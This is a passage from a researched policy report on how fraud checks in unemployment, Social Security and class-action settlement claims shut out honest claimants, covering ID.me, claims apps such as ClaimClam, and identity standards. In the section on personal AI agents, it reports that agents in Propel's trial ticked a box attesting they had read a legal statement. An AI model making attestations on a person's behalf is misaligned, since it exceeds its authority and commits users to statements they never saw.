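The company says it never refuses anyone based on the software alone, and that a person on the video call makes that decision. It also compares each selfie with those of its other users to catch one person posing as several.

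Between 10% and 15% of users could not finish the automated steps. If that share held for unemployment claimants, 1 million to 1.5 million of them needed a video call. People also fail when the company can't find them in records, so the share is not an error rate for face matching. According to the letter, this can happen to young adults, people without a credit history, people living abroad and people who have recently changed their name.

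*Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, reports that in April 2021 the average wait for a video call with ID.me was more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states with data. It was nearly six hours in Washington state and nearly ten in North Dakota. That month, ID.me told the IRS that waits were about two hours. It had also stopped letting people book appointments because it found that appointments were "hindering efficiency".

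A wait of several hours is hardest on people who share a phone or use a library computer. About 15% of American adults had no smartphone in 2021, and 23% had no desktop or laptop.

In New Jersey the average wait was six minutes, which the committees credited to a second company that let applicants prove their identity in person. That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, since ID.me's own in-person service in New Jersey began seven months later.

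In a statement quoted by Technical.ly, ID.me blamed the waits on the enormous number of applicants, the pandemic and outdated state technology. It said more than 80% of users verified themselves without help, typically in under ten minutes, and that it had since invested in staff and technology for future surges. The number of applicants surely explains part of the delay, but the company knew that one user in seven to ten would need help from a person, and staffing those calls was part of the service it had sold to the states.

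### The people who never tried

The best evidence of how flagged claimants responded comes from ID.me's first two state projects, in the summer of 2020. Florida and Georgia had already held up claims that their own systems flagged as suspicious, and they invited those claimants to verify their identities through ID.me. The Florida figures below are based on percentages in ID.me's letter.

| | Florida | Georgia |
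|---|---|---|
| Flagged claimants invited | 52,000 | 78,000 |
| Tried to verify | about 13,500 | about 19,000 |
| Verified | about 11,600 | about 14,000 |
| Tried and failed | about 1,900 | about 5,000 |
| Never tried | about 38,500 | about 59,000 |

At least 20% of the people these two states had flagged were therefore who they said they were. The face check released their claims, which the states' filters had stopped. Florida processed its released claims within 24 hours of the check.

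Nobody has reported who the other 97,500 people were. As with the unanswered IRS letters, many were probably thieves, and others were probably honest people who had found work, missed the message or given up. The Michigan claimants who didn't respond are a reason not to assume that all 97,500 were thieves. The comparison is loose, though, because most people MiDAS accused had claimed in their own names, while a thief using a stranger's name will usually disappear.

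### Whether face matching fails some groups more often

Face-matching software can fail to match an honest person with their own photograph, which blocks or delays a real claim, or it can match a thief with someone else's photograph. Either error rate can differ between groups of people. If honest people in some groups failed to match more often, they would have to join the video queue more often.

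The Labor Department inspector general's *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification Service* warned about this risk in March 2023. Of the 53 state agencies the office surveyed, 24 used a contractor with facial recognition, according to MeriTalk. The inspector general recommended testing the software for bias and giving people a clear way to prove their identity without it, according to Biometric Update's *Gender, race bias risk reported in biometrics used by US Labor Department*.

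The failure rate that ID.me gave Congress doesn't show whether some groups fail more often than others, because neither the company's letter nor the committees' findings break it down by race, sex or age. Groups can have very different failure rates without this showing in the average. For example, if 10% of all applicants fail the automated steps, a group that makes up a fifth of applicants could fail 26% of the time while everyone else fails 6% of the time.

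A laboratory test of the matching software would answer only part of the question, because an applicant also has to own a usable phone, take a clear picture of the document and appear in the right records. Groups may differ more in how often they meet these conditions than in how accurately the software matches them. States would need to count failures at each step among their own applicants.

### Social Security's checks on telephone claims

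The Social Security Administration, which pays US retirement and disability benefits, introduced its check under political pressure. In early 2025 Elon Musk, President Trump and Vice President Vance made false claims about Social Security fraud. An engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's cost-cutting team, said 40% of calls to change bank details came from fraudsters. The agency had actually found that 40% of bank-detail fraud involved a phone call, according to Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* (2025).

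Those two statements are very different. Suppose beneficiaries make a million such calls, and the agency finds 1,000 frauds of this kind, 400 of them by phone. Then 40% of the frauds came by phone, but only 0.04% of the calls were fraudulent.

In March 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that people could no longer claim benefits by phone. It then reversed the decision, and from April 14 people could again file by phone while software checked their accounts for unusual patterns. Anyone the software flagged had to prove their identity in person, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Social Security Flips Again on Phone Claims* (2025). The agency expected it might flag 70,000 of 4.5 million phone claims a year, or 1.6%, according to The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025).

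Staff also had to hold claims for up to three business days while the software ran, which delayed people it never flagged. After staff objected, the agency soon exempted disability claims. By mid-May the check had covered more than 110,000 phone claims and flagged fewer than 1% of them. Two claims were highly likely to be fraudulent, according to internal documents that Government Executive describes.

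The head of operations, Stephen Evangelista, asked the commissioner on May 9 to end the hold. In his memo, which the Social Security Administration (2025) released after a lawsuit, he wrote that none of the flagged cases had shown a high probability of fraud. That differs slightly from the count of two, perhaps because the documents date from different days. He also wrote that the hold had cut field offices' ability to process phone retirement claims on time by 25% and led to a "degradation of public service".

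News reports described this as a 25% slowdown in processing, which doesn't quite match the memo, and the memo doesn't explain how staff measured it. The agency was also receiving record numbers of retirement claims, and had more than 140,000 that were over 60 days old. The hold made that backlog worse but can't have caused most of it, because the hold had been in place for less than a month.

The agency ended the hold on May 17, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025). It kept the software but narrowed it to the most suspicious claims. Under Evangelista's plan, once staff had decided the claims, a special unit would review those the software flagged, so other claimants would not have to wait.

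Two suspicious claims in 110,000 could also mean that the software missed false ones, or that thieves stayed away after the agency announced the check. A few weeks of data can't rule out either possibility. But improper payments make up only 0.3% of the benefits the agency pays, and most of those are mistakes rather than fraud.

A separate check on changes of bank details caught much more. Between March 29 and April 26, 2025, requests involving more than 20,000 Social Security numbers failed a security measure. The agency estimated that these controls had saved $19.9 million. Its evidence was that up to 72% of the people it flagged did not try again, which a spokesperson called a strong indicator that many of the requests were not legitimate. Some of those people may have just given up. But this kind of fraud does exist, and in September 2025 the agency's watchdog published a report on phone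 changes that beneficiaries had not authorised, listed in the Social Security Administration Office of the Inspector General's *News Posts*.

### Blind and low-vision claimants

Some people can't complete a fraud check, and counts of flagged claims don't show what happens to them. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied this among blind and low-vision people who use US government services. They searched Reddit for posts about identity checks and benefit fraud, read 1,091 and kept 219. They also interviewed blind and low-vision people recruited through mailing lists, for about an hour each. The paper gives the number of interviews as 16 in most places and 13 in others.

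Several of the problems came from steps that take a sighted person seconds:

- **One-time codes.** One woman had to leave the login page to fetch a code from her email. When she returned, the page had expired and sent her a new code, and she went round in a loop.
- **Photographs of documents.** The applicant has to line up an identity card in the camera frame. One woman's pictures failed repeatedly, and she lost online access to her benefit letters.
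- **Office terminals.** At a Social Security office, one woman could not see or feel her way around the screen. She brought a friend to read it to her and said her Social Security number aloud in a public room.

The checks could also make these people less secure. Oommen and Sharma found that people rarely gave up when a check was inaccessible, because they needed the benefit. Instead they worked around it, for example by letting a near-stranger read their forms, which exposed the details the check was meant to protect.

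Design made a large difference. One man found ID.me's face check hard to use alone but easily unlocked an iPhone with his face, because the phone guides him with sound and vibration. Another participant had verified her identity for a company without trouble on a video call, where a person told her how to hold the document. ID.me offers such calls, so the long waits of 2021 were harder on blind applicants than on most.

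These findings show how checks fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often. People who agree to be interviewed about identity checks may have had more trouble than most, and the Reddit searches included words such as "fraud" and "delay". Three of the 16 listed participants reported no difficulties of their own. The Reddit posts also included similar complaints from sighted people, one of whom had worked with computers since the 1990s and gave up on the Social Security website after a week.

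Several participants found the telephone easiest to use, so the restrictions of early 2025 were hard on people like them. Having to visit an office is a serious obstacle for others too. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate that in 35 states, more than 10% of older people live over 45 miles from an office. Some participants also worried that criminals could now imitate voices with AI, which might lead agencies to trust phone calls less.

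### The agencies' case, and what a fair comparison needs

Agencies that drop their checks can lose enormous sums, as states did in 2020. A false claim can also directly harm an honest worker, who may find that someone has already claimed in their name.

ID.me argued that its check shuts out fewer people than the checks it replaced. Many agencies used to ask questions drawn from credit files, which thieves can often answer with stolen data. The company cites federal estimates that 26 million Americans had no credit history in 2016 and another 19 million had too little or only old records. ID.me's video calls had verified 4.3 million people, many of whom would probably have failed the older checks. States paid the company only when someone passed or logged in again, so it had no financial reason to refuse honest people.

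ID.me had a reason to make fraud look larger, since fear of fraud brought it customers. In June 2021 its chief executive said thieves had taken more than $400 billion in unemployment benefits. The House committees said this was nearly ten times the potential fraud that the Labor Department's inspector general had found in claims data, and the company could not show them how it had reached its figure. In its letter to Congress, the company cited an estimate of over $350 billion from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, but that estimate had relied on ID.me's $400 billion figure.

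Comparing the two harms depends mostly on what share of the people who fail a check or never finish it are honest, and agencies don't collect that figure. The table illustrates this with the 97,500 people in Florida and Georgia who never tried to verify. It assumes that each claim was worth $9,000, about what four states paid per likely false claim in 2020, and that honest people who dropped out lost the full amount.

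| Honest share of those who never tried | Honest people who lost out | Benefits they lost | Money kept from thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,900 | $44 million | $834 million |
| 25% | 24,400 | $219 million | $658 million |
| 50% | 48,800 | $439 million | $439 million |

In dollars alone, stopping these claims was worthwhile unless more than half of the claimants were honest. But someone who has just lost a job feels a missing payment far more than taxpayers do. If each dollar an honest claimant loses counts as four dollars of public money, stopping the claims did more harm than good if more than 20% of the claimants were honest. The table overstates the harm by not accounting for people who got their benefits later by another route, and understates it by leaving out hardship such as eviction.

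An agency could estimate, without much expense, what share of the people who never tried the fraud check were honest. It could draw 400 of their names at random and ask investigators to contact each person and their former employer. The estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points if investigators settled nearly every case. At three hours a case, the work would take 1,200 hours. The agency would also need to record how long honest people waited for payment, and count failed checks by age, disability and race.

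The Social Security Administration has an even simpler way to test whether requests to change bank details that were never repeated were genuine. Each request concerned a real beneficiary whom the agency already pays, so staff could write to a random sample of these beneficiaries at the address on file and ask whether they had made the call.

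## AI services that file for real claimants

Many of the claims that consumer apps file in bulk for their users are valid, and some of these apps use AI. The best documented example is ClaimClam, a New York company. Administrators rejected its bulk claims in two large settlements in 2023.

ClaimClam's users filled in one form, which took about 15 minutes, according to *Counterproductive ClaimClam* (Vijolan, 2023). The company then used AI and the users' personal details to find settlements they might qualify for, and filed claims for them. It charged at least 15% of any payment, according to Inside Class Actions, a blog by the law firm Covington. Neither source describes the type of AI. Matching people with settlements doesn't require an AI agent, and a fixed set of rules might have done most of the matching.

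### The Juul Labs ruling

The $255 million Juul Labs settlement was separate from Altria's settlement over the same e-cigarettes. Buyers in Juul's sales records received an ID and PIN that loaded their purchases into the claim form, according to *Everything You Need to Know About the $255 Million Juul Class Action*. Other buyers could claim for up to $300 of purchases without documents.

ClaimClam submitted claims in bulk for about 30,000 people. Epiq, the administrator, rejected them, partly because ClaimClam had given potential class members incorrect or misleading information. The class's lawyers supplied the evidence of this. At a hearing in August 2023, Judge William Orrick ordered ClaimClam to provide identifying information about the 30,000 people, according to Angeion Group's *Why a Company Called ClaimClam Is Creating Controversy*.

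ClaimClam, its chief executive and roughly 460 of its users objected to the rejection. On September 19, 2023, Judge Orrick overruled the objections and approved the settlement. He wrote that bulk submissions raise "real risks that Class Members will not receive accurate information" about the settlement and how to claim. He added that they make it harder for the administrator to contact claimants directly, which it must do to detect fraud, check claims and settle disputes. He gave ClaimClam's users three months to file their own claims with Epiq.

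Both reasons would have applied equally to a company that used typists instead of AI. The judge didn't need to find that the claims were false, and he treated the users as possible class members by letting them file again. But they had gone to ClaimClam to avoid the form, so some probably gave up. It is unclear how many filed again.

By July 2023 Epiq had received 6.3 million claims, less than 0.5% of them from ClaimClam. Judge Orrick counted the 6.3 million as an overwhelmingly favourable response, but Epiq approved only 843,451 claimants across the Juul Labs and Altria settlements. If each approved claimant filed once, at most 13% of the 6.3 million claims were valid, and most of the invalid ones came through the ordinary process. Epiq could identify and question ClaimClam, and it rejected the service's 30,000 claims as a group. Nobody has published a check of those claims, so they may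 have been no better than the rest.

With $202 million to share, 30,000 more approved claimants would have cut the average payment from about $240 to about $231, a modest loss for other buyers. ClaimClam's 15% share of the added claimants' payments would have come to about $1 million, a large sum for the company.

### Facebook, Apple and other settlements

Administrators have treated bulk claims quite differently from one settlement to the next.

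| Settlement | Filer | Claims | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, $725 million | ClaimClam | about 15,000 | Angeion rejected them for lack of identifying information |
| Juul Labs, $255 million | ClaimClam | about 30,000 | Epiq rejected them, and the judge let users file individually |
| Apple's Siri, $95 million | ClaimsHero | thousands planned | Angeion refused third-party filers, and the judge declined to overrule it |
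| Student financial aid antitrust case | ClaimsHero | more than 1,500 | ClaimsHero submitted them to Angeion successfully |

Angeion had the strongest reason for refusal in the Facebook case, which concerned the Cambridge Analytica scandal. People claimed by giving the name, email address or phone number of whoever had set up the account, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Without such details, an administrator can't match a claim to an account or ask the person about it. *ClaimClam and Class Action Settlements* reports that class lawyers also questioned whether ClaimClam's claims came from real class members who knew about them. The order doesn't confirm that suspicion or mention ClaimClam. The company's lawyer, Matt Borden, told the judge that some people have difficulty making claims and should be allowed to hire help.

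ClaimsHero is a start-up that takes 25% of payouts and describes itself as a law firm licensed in Arizona. In the spring of 2025 it had 125,000 users and wanted to file for those who qualified in the Siri settlement, according to Grieve, in *Don’t Make This Mistake When Claiming Your Payout in a Class-Action Settlement*. Apple's lawyers argued against it on three grounds:

- **Fraud.** Third-party submissions would increase the risk of fraudulent claims.
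- **Payment.** The money would go to ClaimsHero first, so Angeion would not know whether class members ever received it. Some might come back for their share after the fund had run out.
- **Attestation.** Each claimant had to attest that they had owned a Siri device and that it had activated when they did not intend it to.

Angeion could easily have solved the payment problem by paying class members directly and leaving ClaimsHero to bill them. The attestation is harder to fix, because only the user can know whether Siri switched itself on during a conversation. ClaimsHero's chief executive, Matt Freund, told Grieve that the company would have asked users to confirm their eligibility before it filed, but Angeion would still have had to trust the company's record of their answers. The judge denied ClaimsHero's motion on June 13, 2025. Grieve reports Apple's arguments but not the judge's reasons.

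### Whether the help is worth the fee

Few eligible people file claims. Vijolan puts the rate at 4% to 9% for consumer class actions, a figure that apparently comes from ClaimClam's founder. In the Evenflo settlement, only 3.3% of people with a one-click link used it. Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told Grieve that "getting 75% through ClaimsHero is better than getting nothing".

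His argument depends on how many users would have filed anyway. On a $40 payment with a 25% fee, someone who would have filed alone loses $10, and someone who would not have filed gains $30. Users therefore gain overall unless more than 75% of them would have filed alone. Grieve reports fees of 15% to 40%, and that threshold falls from 85% at the lowest fee to 60% at the highest. People who sign up for a claims app are probably more motivated than average, but it seems unlikely that most of them would have filed for every settlement the app finds.

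Whether these services benefit the class as a whole also depends on the type of settlement. In a per-claim settlement, the defendant pays more for each extra valid claim. In a fixed-fund settlement that pays out everything, as Juul Labs' did, an extra claimant's money comes from other class members. The service then spreads the money among more of the people it was meant for, but its fee leaves the class with less in total.

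A percentage fee also rewards volume, as Vijolan points out, because the company earns the same from an invalid claim that gets paid as from a valid one. ClaimClam said in 2025 that it had recovered about $1.3 million for over 40,000 people, or about $32 each. A 15% fee would have earned it about $5 per person, leaving little to spend on checking eligibility. Another service, Settlemate, charges $34.99 a year but promises a refund if the subscription does not pay for itself, so it also benefits when more claims succeed. Lewis says, however, that most platforms don't want to submit invalid claims because administrators could cut them off.

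Covington's lawyers cite a 2018 report by a subcommittee of the federal committee on civil court rules, which said that up to 40% or 50% of claimants in some mass injury cases might have unsupportable claims. Some had never used the product. One explanation was that firms advertised for clients and collected names in the hope of a settlement. The estimate covers injury lawsuits, not claims apps, and Covington defends companies against such suits. But it shows that real people can authorise large numbers of bad claims without any AI.

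Regulators have mostly objected to the advertising. *Class Action Co. Will Reform Biz Practices, DC AG Says* (Sullivan, 2024) reports that ClaimClam agreed in December 2024 to change its practices after an investigation by the attorney general of Washington, D.C. According to The Washington Informer, the company had failed to tell people that it had no connection with the cases it promoted, that they could file for free, and that many of the cases had not settled and might never settle. The attorney general said his office had acted before anyone was seriously harmed. ClaimClam said its website had always carried disclaimers and that it had now added them to its advertisements.

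### How administrators sort bulk filers

Bulk filing is normal in some kinds of case. Banks and other institutions file most claims in securities settlements on behalf of the investors whose shares they hold, according to Epiq's *Third-Party Filers*. They send data files containing many claims, which they have been able to upload through an Epiq online portal since July 2024. JND (2025), the administrator of the Realtors settlements over estate agents' commissions, also set up a bulk process for large filers. These claims are as automated as ClaimClam's, but they are usually based on trading or purchase records, and the administrator often knows the filer.

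Kroll, where Lewis works, considers who is filing as well as how many claims they file. It treats law firms, consumer apps, bots and firms that buy up people's claims as separate categories. It looks for duplicates, checks identities, limits how fast claims can arrive and examines device data. It also keeps records to show the court how it decided on suspicious claims, and sometimes contacts the filer or claimant to fix a defect.

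Firms that buy claims offer class members a small sum up front and a share of any later recovery. Some then take large numbers of people out of a settlement to negotiate separately. In *Stark v. Patreon*, a California case, the court in November 2024 invalidated a large batch of assignments (transfers of people's claims) and opt-outs that one filer had submitted for real people. Their consent was ineffective for reasons that included defective signatures or paperwork and conflicts with the court-approved notice.

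*ClaimsHero says it solves class-action woes; US judge fears 'extortion'* (Swift, 2025) reports that ClaimsHero was in litigation with TikTok and Anthropic, and that a federal judge suspected it of using claims to force technology companies to pay.

The timing of claims is a poor guide to who sent them. Lewis writes that the first batch may come entirely from apps, before class members have received notice. Epiq's staff say third-party filers commonly wait until the deadline and then submit incomplete claims. To manage this, Epiq gives each filer a dedicated contact and advises the parties to state in the settlement agreement what information a bulk claim must contain and what happens when two filers claim for the same person. Although Epiq rejected ClaimClam's 30,000 claims, its staff say that well-managed third-party filers have raised claims rates in some settlements. Epiq also warns that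 these filers can cause delays and give claimants outdated information.

### Personal AI agents in 2026

These arrangements assume that the filer is a company. Epiq can assign a contact to a firm with 30,000 clients, but not to 30,000 people who each ask their own AI agent to file a claim. No court or settlement administrator appears to have published a rule for that situation.

Some of the objections to ClaimClam would not apply to a personal agent. The administrator could write to the claimant and pay them directly, and nobody would take a percentage. The agent could still misinform its user, and the attestation would remain a problem. In Propel's trial with food benefit forms, the agents ticked the box confirming that they had read the legal statement. On a claim form, this could commit a person to a statement they had never seen.

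US courts have begun to regulate AI in lawsuits, and their rules could be adapted to settlement claims. *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (Mohamed and Curran, 2026) lists several examples. Since May 2026, the state courts for Miami-Dade and Broward counties in Florida have required lawyers and people representing themselves to disclose any use of generative AI and certify that they checked the result. A federal judge in Colorado requires every filer to certify that a person has reviewed any AI-drafted text. These rules cover court filings, not settlement claim forms. A similar rule for claims would let an agent fill in the form if the claimant reviewed it and personally confirmed the attestation. A careless user could easily break this rule by letting the agent confirm the attestation too.

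Mohamed and Curran, who defend businesses, report that companies increasingly face claims from people who use AI to research the law and write demand letters, complaints and arbitration papers. They give no counts to show the size of the increase. Each dispute also produces more paperwork, because one person can now generate many motions and letters quickly. Some of the filings cite court cases that don't exist or misquote real ones.

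They still advise businesses not to treat the use of AI as evidence that a claim lacks merit, since it can also help people with limited means present a good claim clearly. Signs of unchecked AI text should lead to further review, not automatic dismissal. They warn just as firmly against paying weak claims to get rid of them, because that invites repeat and copycat filings. The sender of a demand letter is usually a real, named person, so the business mainly has to find out whether the alleged facts are true.

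### Why detecting bots doesn't settle the matter

A payer needs to know whether a claim was filed for a real, eligible person and whether that person authorised it. Bot detection checks only how the form was filled in.

| | Eligible person authorised the claim | No eligible person authorised it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person filled in the form** | A buyer who files alone | The paid filer in the charges against Phillip Digennaro |
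| **Software filled in the form** | A Juul buyer who signed up with ClaimClam | A bot that invents claimants |

A perfect bot detector would show whether a person or software filed a claim, but the payer needs to know whether the claim is honest. The detector would pass every false claim that a person typed and refuse every honest claimant who used software. If 5% of honest claimants used an agent, it would refuse 5,000 of the 100,000 honest claims in the earlier example. That is as many as the whole filter refused in that example, and the number would grow as more people used agents.

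Detecting that software filed a claim can still help reviewers decide which claims to check more closely. When nearly all software-filed claims are false, as they probably were among the blocked attempts of 2024, a claim from a bot deserves suspicion. Detection becomes less useful as honest people adopt the same tools, and finding out from blocked claims how far that has gone requires investigating a sample of them.

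Authorisation and eligibility also need separate evidence. A purchase record for a Juul device doesn't show that the buyer hired ClaimClam, and a signed agreement with ClaimClam doesn't show that the signer bought the device. The ID and PIN in the Juul notices came closer to covering both, because they were linked to a purchase and the buyer could choose to give them to a filer. However, a thief who had the notice could use them too, which proposed credentials that prove delegation are meant to prevent. Where buyers have no code, the administrator can ask them whether they bought the product and hired the filer, but this requires contact details, which ClaimClam's Facebook claims lacked.

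## Ways of checking claims and whom each one shuts out

A payer can check a claim against its own records, the claimant's documents, proof of the claimant's identity, or the account that will receive the money. It can also pay in stages, audit a sample, or agree on terms that limit the loss when its checks fail. AI agents weaken some of these methods much more than others, and each method shuts out different honest claimants.

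### Records the payer already holds

When an administrator pays known buyers without a claim form, false claimants have nothing to file, and AI agents don't help them.

The Federal Trade Commission study of older settlements also measured how many people each method reaches. Where settlements required a claim, the median claims rate was 9%, but the average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%, because large settlements drew proportionally fewer claims. People who received cheques without filing a claim cashed 55% of them, while people who had filed cashed 77%.

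| Typical payment | Cheques cashed, no claim form | Cheques cashed after a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 | 39% | 68% |
| $10 to $50 | 52% | 76% |
| $50 to $100 | 81% | 91% |
| $100 to $200 | 83% | 92% |
| Over $200 | 75% | 94% |

The middle column covers only 18 settlements, one of them in the $100 to $200 row, but the difference in reach is large. In settlements with a claim form, about three to eight of every 100 people notified filed, won approval and cashed the cheque, compared with 55 of every 100 who were paid in settlements without a form.

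A commentator in Bloomberg Law argued that the low cashing rate supports using claim forms, partly because they prevent fraud. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, concluded from the same study that settlements should pay without claims whenever possible. Public Citizen has the better argument where good records exist, because people sometimes fail to cash cheques they are entitled to after moving house or mistaking the cheques for scams. Better customer records in the settlements that paid directly may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

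Newer figures for digital payments look better than they are. Western Alliance Bank reports that 98% of its digital payments succeed, but those recipients chose to be paid that way. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission sent electronic refunds to people whose postal addresses it lacked, and an average of 41% accepted them.

Direct payment misses buyers who are not in the records, such as those who paid cash in a shop, and buyers whose details are out of date. In the 2019 study, 13% of notices were undeliverable.

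A payer that needs a response from a known buyer can send them a unique code, as Evenflo's administrator did. An AI agent can't guess a long random code, though a thief can steal one. The main weakness is that many honest people ignore the notice. In the ten settlements with data, recipients opened only 14% of the emails sent. When the commission tested sample notices online with 8,000 people, 40.5% understood what they had to do to get a refund. Settlements that contacted people at least twice had a median claims rate of 17%, against 8% for a single attempt. Notices that prominently mentioned payment in plain English had claims rates about ten percentage points higher. The study can't show that these features caused the difference, but both would cost little to try.

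### The claimant's documents

Receipts and photographs protect small payments less now that AI makes forgery easy. They are still useful when the payer can check them with whoever issued them, as the IRS does with wage statements.

Requiring documents shuts out people who never kept them, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that forms requiring original receipts or a notary had claims rates about 27 percentage points lower than the easiest forms. That estimate is based on about three forms and narrowly misses the usual test of statistical significance. It also can't be literally right, because a baseline settlement in the same model has a claims rate of only about 21%, which can't fall by 27 points.

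Forms with moderately difficult questions, such as where the buyer bought the product, had about the same claims rate as the easiest forms. The margin of error was about 20 points, so this is weak evidence that such questions do not reduce claims.

### Proof of identity

Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, set out the current US federal standard for identity proofing. They wrote it for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and organisations outside government may adopt it voluntarily. It has three levels of assurance. At the middle level, applicants typically present two pieces of evidence, such as a driving licence and a phone account, and then show that the evidence is theirs in one of three ways:

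- **Automated match.** Software compares the applicant's face, or another physical feature, with the one on the document or in official records.
- **No automated match.** A trained person compares the face with the photograph, or the applicant returns a code sent to a postal address that the provider has confirmed with an official source.
- **Digital evidence.** The applicant logs in to an account linked to the evidence or presents a digitally signed ID.

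The standard prohibits providers from verifying identity with personal questions, such as those drawn from credit files, and recommends that they offer more than one of the three routes.

An automated system can meet the standard and still stop many honest people. The standard allows document scanners to reject up to one genuine document in ten, and face matching to fail up to one honest person in 100. Of a million honest applicants who each tried once, up to 100,000 would fail the scan and up to 9,000 more would fail the face match. The combined failure rate, up to about 11%, is close to ID.me's 10% to 15%, though missing records caused some of ID.me's failures.

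The standard also limits how much worse face matching may perform for any group by sex, age or skin tone. A group's error rate may be at most 25% higher than the overall rate, so software that fails 0.6% of all honest applicants may fail no more than 0.75% of any group. There is no such limit for document scanning, which causes more than nine-tenths of the failures in this example.

Forged images and video are the main way AI weakens identity proofing. Temoshok and colleagues write that every kind of remote check has some vulnerability, and that current defences are "not sufficient to address all possible cases". Providers must check for signs of forgery, and staff on video calls must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face. Blind applicants may find such requests hard to follow.

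A code sent by post is much harder to defeat in bulk, because each false claimant needs access to a different real address. The standard accepts such codes as a "reasonable deterrence against scaled, high-volume attacks", but warns that relatives can intercept them. The codes also delay payment by several days and don't work for people without a stable address.

The standard recommends offering "trusted referees", trained staff who weigh each person's circumstances, to people who can't complete the usual steps. Those who may need a referee include disabled, older and homeless people, victims of identity theft, and people without a bank account. Applicants may also bring someone to vouch for them, if the provider has verified that person's identity. Providers must document how they handle exceptions. NIST describes exception handling as mandatory but flexible, so a provider can comply without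 offering a referee.

Researchers at New York University and Temple University found a weakness in the first draft of the guidelines. The Digital Welfare State Project warned that the risk assessment will fail if an agency uses too narrow a definition of the people it might exclude.

Identity proofing can't establish that the claimant is owed anything, and it is a heavy demand for a $5 payment.

### Proof of personhood

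A personhood credential would show that a claimant is a real person without showing which one. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed that an issuer, such as a government, give each eligible person at most one. A website that accepts the credential would see a pseudonym that works only on that site. The site could recognise a returning person, but neither it nor the issuer could trace what that person did elsewhere. The proposal relies on AI being unable to appear in person before an issuer or forge the cryptography.

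A settlement administrator could accept one claim per credential, which would stop invented claimants almost completely. With one credential, Phillip Digennaro could have received one payment from each of the 107 settlements in the charges against him, or about $5,150 instead of the alleged $1.3 million. However, if each settlement counted as a separate service, the privacy protection would prevent its administrator from seeing that the same person had also claimed in the other 106, a pattern that might otherwise expose the filer.

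Under the proposal, a person could also use the credential to show that an AI agent acts for them without giving their name, and a service could link several agents to the same person. If an agent caused harm and the person did not put it right, the service could temporarily suspend their ability to verify agents. This would help with claimants who ask a personal AI agent to fill in the form. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the credential alone would not identify someone well enough to sue them, so it could not enforce a statement made under penalty of perjury.

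In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose identity binding, in which a provider would verify a person's legal identity and link it to their agent. The payer might learn only that a real person was responsible, while authorised parties could obtain the name for legal action. They also propose separate channels for agents, which would let a payer handle agent traffic openly instead of trying to detect it. These ideas need wide adoption, because an agent's ID is useful only if payers recognise it.

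Adler and colleagues warn in a footnote that screening with these credentials might make it harder for legitimate recipients to get aid, because paperwork already keeps many eligible people from claiming. About 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document, so credentials based on government ID would leave them out at first. Refugees may have particular trouble getting or keeping one. Adler and colleagues suggest offering extra features to people who have the credential but not requiring it for the basic service. But an optional credential would not stop false claims unless the payer checked claimants without one in another way.

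The proposal faces other objections too:

- **Renting.** People could let a fraudster use their credentials for a fee. Some Americans have already opened bank accounts for student aid thieves, so paying for credentials is a plausible next step.
- **Power.** A single issuer could exclude people or favour certain services. Adler and colleagues want several issuers for this reason, but then one person might hold several credentials.
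- **Benefits.** An unemployment agency has to know who the claimant is to check their wages, so an anonymous credential would add little.

The last objection means that personhood credentials would mainly suit settlements and other small payments.

### Limits on payout destinations

The payer can limit how many claims it will pay to one account or address, or require the account to be in the claimant's name. These checks work better against AI agents than most, unless AI also makes bank accounts easier to open.

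A limit on payments per account within one settlement may not catch a careful filer. Digennaro's accounts allegedly averaged about one payment for every two settlements, and fewer than two payments each even in the Vimeo settlement, so a limit of two per account would probably have caught little. The limit would have to apply across settlements, which would require administrators or payment companies to share data.

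A limit on claims per account or address can exclude couples who share an account, people in shelters or care homes who share an address, and people who rely on a relative's account. A payer can reduce the harm by asking about extra claims to the same destination rather than rejecting them automatically.

Email addresses are a much weaker signal because they cost almost nothing. Western Alliance Bank reports that filers moved to two large, established providers after administrators became suspicious of new and foreign email domains. Claims with addresses from those providers rose from about 63,000 in 2021 to 52.7 million in 2023, then fell to 20.2 million in 2024. The bank warns against refusing all such claims because some honest claimants use the same providers.

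### Matching records across programmes

Data matching compares a claim with records held elsewhere, such as lists of deaths, prisoners, wages or claims in other states. It stops claims that contradict a record or use the same details too often, however well they are written. But it may miss a thief who makes a single claim with a living person's real details.

A match is a reason to investigate a claim, but it does not prove fraud. In the four pandemic audits, states confirmed fraud by 85% of sampled claimants flagged for a dead person's number, 63% of those flagged for a suspicious email, 56% of those flagged for a prisoner's number and 25% of those flagged for claims in several states. These percentages are rough because of how the auditors chose the samples.

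Temoshok and colleagues require identity providers to check death records for every applicant. They recommend checking for unusual numbers of transactions in a short time and having payers tell providers how fraud investigations turned out, including when investigators found no fraud. The Labor Department had no such results from states during the pandemic.

Sharing data also spreads mistakes. Someone wrongly linked to fraud could be refused by every programme that uses the list, and may not know where the error began. The standard advises providers to consider how recent fraud data is, and requires them to warn users about the privacy effects of sharing it between companies. People with changed names or newly issued numbers probably face a higher risk of a false match.

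### Paying in stages and auditing at random

A payer can also release a small part of the money at once and the rest after a check. During the pandemic, for example, a state could have paid one week's $600 supplement on a backdated claim and held the rest until staff had verified the claimant's identity. A false claim that failed the check would have cost $600 in supplements instead of up to $4,800. Honest claimants would have had some money for food while they waited, though perhaps not enough for overdue rent.

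Each stage has to test something new, because AI agents can easily certify every week that a claimant is still unemployed, or appear to attend an online class. Making claimants wait unpaid while checking little is worse, as the Social Security Administration's hold on telephone claims showed.

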